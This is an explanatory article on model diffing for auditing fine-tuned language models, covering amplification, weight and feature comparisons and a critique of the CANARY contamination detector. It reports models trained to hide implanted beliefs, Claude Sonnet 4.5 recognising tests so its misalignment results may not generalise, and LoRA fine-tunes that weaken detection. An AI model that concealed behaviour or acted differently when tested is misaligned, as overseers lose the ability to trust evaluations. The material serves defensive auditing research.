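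The evaluator also chooses α. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, point out that α counts multiples of the change that a particular fine-tune made, so the same value is a larger step for a heavier fine-tune. Two models' amplified rates at equal α are therefore not comparable. To get an actual rate, the evaluator needs the weights or the extrapolation described in the previous section, which Reichherzer and colleagues combine with amplification and which Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, apply to a model and its less safe variant.

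Strong amplification also damages the text. Suppose training raises a word's probability from 1 in a billion to 1 in 10 million, again a hundredfold increase. Amplifying with α = 1 raises it only to 1 in 100,000. Reaching 9% requires α = 3, and at that strength the exaggerated differences in style and punctuation may turn the response into nonsense. In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) describe this as a limit on what amplification can bring out, because a very improbable token may need stronger amplification than coherent text allows.

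According to the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, Anthropic used amplification on a production model by exaggerating the difference between Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The amplified model said more often, and earlier in its response, that a scenario looked like a test. It was also blunter, and sometimes opened with an offer of "a reality check". Anthropic takes this as a sign that measures against sycophancy could lead to rudeness if taken too far. The result shows which way training moved the model, but not how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 itself is rude.

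Like subtraction, amplification does not help detect harm that the two models share. If both assign a harmful word the same logit, the difference is zero at any α.

### Looking for differences nobody has named

An evaluator using amplification still has to choose prompts and decide what counts as harm. Model diffing is a broader family of methods that search for any systematic difference between two models, including kinds of misbehaviour nobody has thought to test for.

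The simplest version uses only the models' responses. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, gave two models the same 1,000 prompts from WildChat. A language model described how each pair of responses differed, and software grouped similar descriptions into hypotheses, which the researchers tested on 500 new prompts. For a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, the method produced the hypothesis that it gives harmful advice. This hypothesis applied to only 17 of the new prompts (3.4%), but it identified the right model in all 17.

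That is a good result for a rate of 3.4%. A difference that appears on one prompt in 10,000 has only about a 10% chance of appearing even once among 1,000 prompts, and it would have to recur to form a group. Kempf and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell from their evaluation which true differences the methods missed.

They describe one such miss, in which a version of Google's Gemma 2 9B had been fine-tuned to assume that the user is a woman. Neither of the two methods they tried found this assumption, although both detected that the model's answers had become shorter and worse. Few WildChat prompts are likely to bring out the assumption, and it seldom appeared even in the answers to those.

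Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried to overcome the limits of fixed prompts by using an agent that writes its own. The agent has up to ten rounds to query the two models being compared. It can request up to five responses to each prompt from both models, and it must test its hypotheses before reporting them. It found, for example, that one model avoided the letter "e" whenever the prompt contained quotation marks, a trigger present in only 6 of the 50 prompts used to start its searches. It reported few false differences when the two models were identical. It nearly always did better on subtle changes than a similar agent with access to only one model.

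The agent also missed the assumption about the user's gender. Google DeepMind attributes this to fine-tuning, which it says had changed the test model in other, more obvious ways. That may be true, but an evaluator looking for rare harm will often face the same situation, because a new release differs from the old one in hundreds of harmless ways. Five samples per prompt are also far too few to find something that happens once in 10,000 responses to any prompt.

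### Comparing logits and weights

An evaluator with access to logits doesn't have to wait for a rare token to appear. Kocher and colleagues run both models over ordinary web text and record, at each position, the 100 tokens whose logits rose most. They then rank tokens by how often each appears in these lists. About 1,000 texts, with 30 positions in each, are enough.

Researchers applied this method to a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that had been trained to hold 52 false beliefs about the preferences of reward models, which score outputs during training. The model had then been trained to hide these beliefs. The top tokens pointed to at least a third of them. For instance, "chocolate" ranked highly, and one belief was that recipes score better if they include chocolate. The method also worked when ordinary text made up two-thirds of the fine-tuning data, although adding this text weakened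 an older method based on activations.

A list of tokens is only a lead, though. If "chocolate" is on the list, the evaluator still doesn't know what the model does with chocolate or how often. The list also depends on the text used. Kocher and colleagues found a belief about colour words in Spanish answers only when they used Spanish or multilingual text.

Other researchers compare the models' weights. *SVD on weight differences for model auditing* splits the change in each weight matrix into components and keeps only the strongest, hoping that it holds the hidden behaviour and that the weaker ones hold the training to conceal it. The method was tested on *AuditBench* (2026), a set of 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours. An investigating agent found the behaviour 85% to 98% of the time in models trained on documents that describe it, but only 18% to 38% of the time in models trained on example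 conversations. In a model with 52 false beliefs, the strongest component alone revealed none, and the top three revealed three. A later paper, *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, reports that amplifying logit differences does about as well on the benchmark, and that a reference model with a safety prompt can replace the original model.

These success rates are probably optimistic for real releases. *AuditBench* warns that its models are narrow fine-tunes with deliberately implanted behaviours, which may be easier to find than a problem that emerges gradually over long training.

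### Comparing internal features

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features, chosen from many thousands. People can often tell what a feature represents by looking at the texts that activate it. Anthropic used one to compare an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the final model. On tests of misalignment, several of the features whose activation had increased most were related to fake or fictional content, which suggested that the model had learned to recognise tests.

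Claude Sonnet 4.5 took no misaligned actions on 100 scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave, which puts the upper bound on its rate of misaligned actions in such scenarios at about 3%. The comparison of snapshots suggested a reason this result might not hold outside a test, which running more scenarios would not have revealed. When researchers suppressed internal directions connected with fiction and testing, misaligned actions appeared in up to 8% or 9% of scenarios for some directions. Suppressing ten randomly chosen features produced none.

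Feature comparisons also produce many false leads. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) describes a tool that compares models with different architectures and separates the features they share from those found in only one model. One comparison can produce thousands of candidates, but few are important. The researchers confirmed some by turning the feature up or down and watching the responses change. A feature for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party, found in two Chinese models, appeared in all five runs, and one for American exceptionalism appeared in four out of five.

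A repeatable difference from the reference model can still be an artifact. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that fine-tuning can rotate the direction that represents a concept, so a tool may report a new feature when the model has only stored an old one differently. An evaluator should check any feature reported as new, just as they would check a flag from an unreliable judge.

### CANARY

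The comparisons so far produce leads for someone to follow up. Parekh (2026), in *CANARY*, aims instead for an alarm with a calculated detection limit. The aim is to detect whether someone has mixed harmful examples into a model's fine-tuning data, without generating any text. The method works as follows:

1. Run the original model and the fine-tuned model on the same 10 to 30 prompts, and record each one's hidden state (its activations at a middle layer) at the last token.
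2. Subtract the original's hidden state from the fine-tuned model's.
3. Convert the difference into features with a sparse autoencoder trained on the original model.
4. Set to zero the features that amplification suppresses most. These mostly reflect formatting, punctuation and tone.
5. Convert the remaining features back, and add up the squares to get a score for the prompt.
6. Average the scores and sound the alarm if the result is more than two standard deviations above the average for clean fine-tunes.

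Removing the style features serves the same purpose as subtracting false flags, because any fine-tune changes a model's style, and those changes could hide the ones that matter.

Parekh calls the method "zero-label" because nobody labels prompts or outputs as harmful. But the last step needs scores from known-clean fine-tunes on similar data. If the evaluator has only a few of these, her estimate of the background will be rough, as it would be when setting any other decision threshold.

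Parekh fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small open model, on medical advice of which 1% to 20% was harmful. A score based on the model's hidden states had an AUROC of 1.000 at every level. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen contaminated case scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Fine-tuning on a harmless legal persona or on random tokens gave about 0.5, which is good evidence that the score doesn't simply detect fine-tuning. Amplified outputs showed harm only once 7.5% of the training data was harmful. Parekh concludes that hidden states reveal contamination at a level 7.5 times lower than any output-based method can.

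### The output test

The evidence for the 7.5% figure is much weaker than for the 1% figure because the output test used only 30 prompts. If none of 30 responses is harmful, the exact 95% upper bound on the harm rate is 9.5%. The models with 1% to 5% contamination could therefore have given harmful responses to nearly one prompt in ten.

At 7.5% contamination, the harm rate was 13.3%, or 4 responses out of 30. Suppose a less contaminated model gave no harmful responses out of 30. If both models had the same true rate, all four harmful responses would come from the more contaminated model by chance about 5.6% of the time. The increase at 7.5% could therefore be due to chance.

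The test also counted a model as detectable only if its harm rate was above 5%, which takes at least two harmful responses in 30 samples. Goodfire's fine-tune with 5% bad medical advice gave a harmful response in one of 30 amplified samples. A model with that true rate would give fewer than two in 30 samples about 74% of the time. Goodfire easily detected it with more samples, although on a different model and question.

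Another experiment in *CANARY* is hard to reconcile with the claim that outputs look clean at 5% contamination. To show that the method can also repair a model, Parekh suppressed 16 features in a model with 5% contamination and lowered its harm rate from 70% to 10%. This experiment presumably used different prompts or a different definition of harm, but an evaluator using that test would have needed only a few responses to notice something wrong.

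### The detection-limit formula

Parekh also gives a formula for the lowest contamination share that the method can detect. If the scores of clean and contaminated cases both follow normal distributions with standard deviation σ, and their averages differ by Δ, then

AUROC = Φ(Δ / (σ√2))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The formula assumes that the difference grows in proportion to the contamination share ρ, so that Δ = cρ. Solving for ρ gives

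ρ at the limit = Φ⁻¹(target AUROC) × σ√2 / c

For the small Qwen model, Parekh gives σ = 0.59 and c ≈ 25 and states a limit of about 0.3%. But for a target AUROC of 0.95, Φ⁻¹ is 1.645, and the formula gives

1.645 × 0.59 × 1.414 / 25 = 0.055

or 5.5%, about 18 times higher. With the printed values, a limit of 0.3% corresponds to an AUROC of 0.54, barely better than guessing. Treating c as the shift per percentage point doesn't help, because the limit is then 0.055%.

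The larger problem is the assumption of proportional growth. Parekh reports Cohen's d (the difference between the averages divided by the standard deviation) for each contamination share. Multiplying d by 0.59 and dividing by the share gives the value of c implied by each result.

| Contamination share | Reported Cohen's d | Implied c | Limit for AUROC 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.28 | 194 | 0.7% |
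| 5% | 3.47 | 41 | 3.4% |
| 7.5% | 3.31 | 26 | 5.3% |
| 10% | 2.99 | 18 | 7.8% |
| 20% | 3.67 | 11 | 12.7% |

From the first row to the last, d grows by 12%. If the formula were right, d would grow twentyfold and c would be the same in every row. The printed value of 25 fits only the row for 7.5%. The calculated limit depends almost entirely on which row is used, and in every row it is between about 60% and 80% of the contamination share that Parekh tested.

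The flat values of d suggest the score works more like a switch, which 1% harmful data is enough to turn on. That would be good for detection, but it means nobody can calculate from these results where the signal fades. An experiment with 0.1% or 0.01% harmful data would show this directly. It would also help rule out an unintended difference between the clean and contaminated training runs, which could produce the same flat pattern. The tests with the legal persona and random tokens make such a difference less likely, but they don't exclude it.

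If the scores were normally distributed, d = 3.28 would imply an AUROC of 0.990, which is lower than the reported value. An alarm set at two standard deviations would also miss about 10% of contaminated cases, whereas *CANARY* reports no misses. Real scores need not be normal, which could explain the difference, but a perfect result may also reflect a small number of training runs. Scores from 30 prompts on one fine-tuned model aren't 30 independent tests of whether the method detects contaminated models, because chance variation in that model's training run affects them all.

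### Whether the autoencoder helps

*CANARY* compares the full method with simpler ones on the related task of picking out harmful prompts among benign ones. The size of the hidden-state difference alone gave an AUROC of 0.88. Adding the autoencoder and removing the style features together raised it to 0.96.

But logit KL, a simpler measure that needs no autoencoder, also reached 0.96. It compares the two models' probabilities for the next token and adds up the differences. Parekh argues that the autoencoder is still worth having because its features show what has changed and allow someone to suppress it, which is a fair argument for using it in repairs. For detection, the tie undermines the claim that no output-based method could match hidden states, since next-token probabilities are the model's output before sampling. Parekh does not report comparing the two methods on the main task of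 detecting contaminated models, so logit KL might do just as well there.

### Where the alarm is weaker

On SmolLM2-1.7B, another small model, the AUROC was only about 0.82. Parekh attributes this to a much larger standard deviation in the clean scores, 578 instead of 0.59, and says the formula predicts it. But the two models' scores may be on different scales, so σ is hard to interpret without c, and *CANARY* gives c only for Qwen. The stated limit for SmolLM2 is 4.5%. If that is the contamination needed for an AUROC of 0.95, the formula predicts about 0.97 at 5% contamination, well above the observed 0.82.

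The AUROC also fell to between 0.82 and 0.86 when Parekh fine-tuned Qwen with LoRA, a common method that saves compute by training small add-on matrices, called an adapter, instead of all the weights. Under the normal assumption, an alarm at two standard deviations would catch only about a quarter to a third of these contaminated models. Parekh calls this way of avoiding detection "self-defeating" because such a small change to the weights should also limit how much harm an attacker can implant. The AuditBench models give some reason to doubt that. According to *SVD on weight differences for model auditing*, all 56 were made with LoRA, and in the adapter it examines, most of the weight changes were concentrated in one or two directions. That was evidently enough to implant a behaviour and train the model not to confess it.

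No model in the study had more than about 2 billion parameters. Parekh says the most important next step is to test models with 70 billion or more.

### What the 1% refers to

CANARY's 1% is a contamination share, so it can't be compared with the detection limits in earlier sections, which are proportions of harmful outputs. In the Goodfire experiment, 5% contamination led to one harmful answer in 10,000 responses to one question, a rate 500 times lower than the contamination share. The relation between the two also depends heavily on the prompts, as the GPT-4o fine-tunes on insecure code showed.

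An alarm can also correctly detect a problem in the training data but be a false alarm for the outputs, if the model never acts on what it learned. The score measures the change from the original model, so a low score doesn't rule out harm that the original already produced.

The score may be more useful for choosing prompts. In one contaminated model, Parekh found harmful responses to 97% of the top-ranked prompts and 23% of the middle-ranked ones. An evaluator could use this ranking as a filter, then read the responses to confirm which are harmful. But jailbreak prompts tended to score low, so the evaluator would also need to sample low-ranked prompts.
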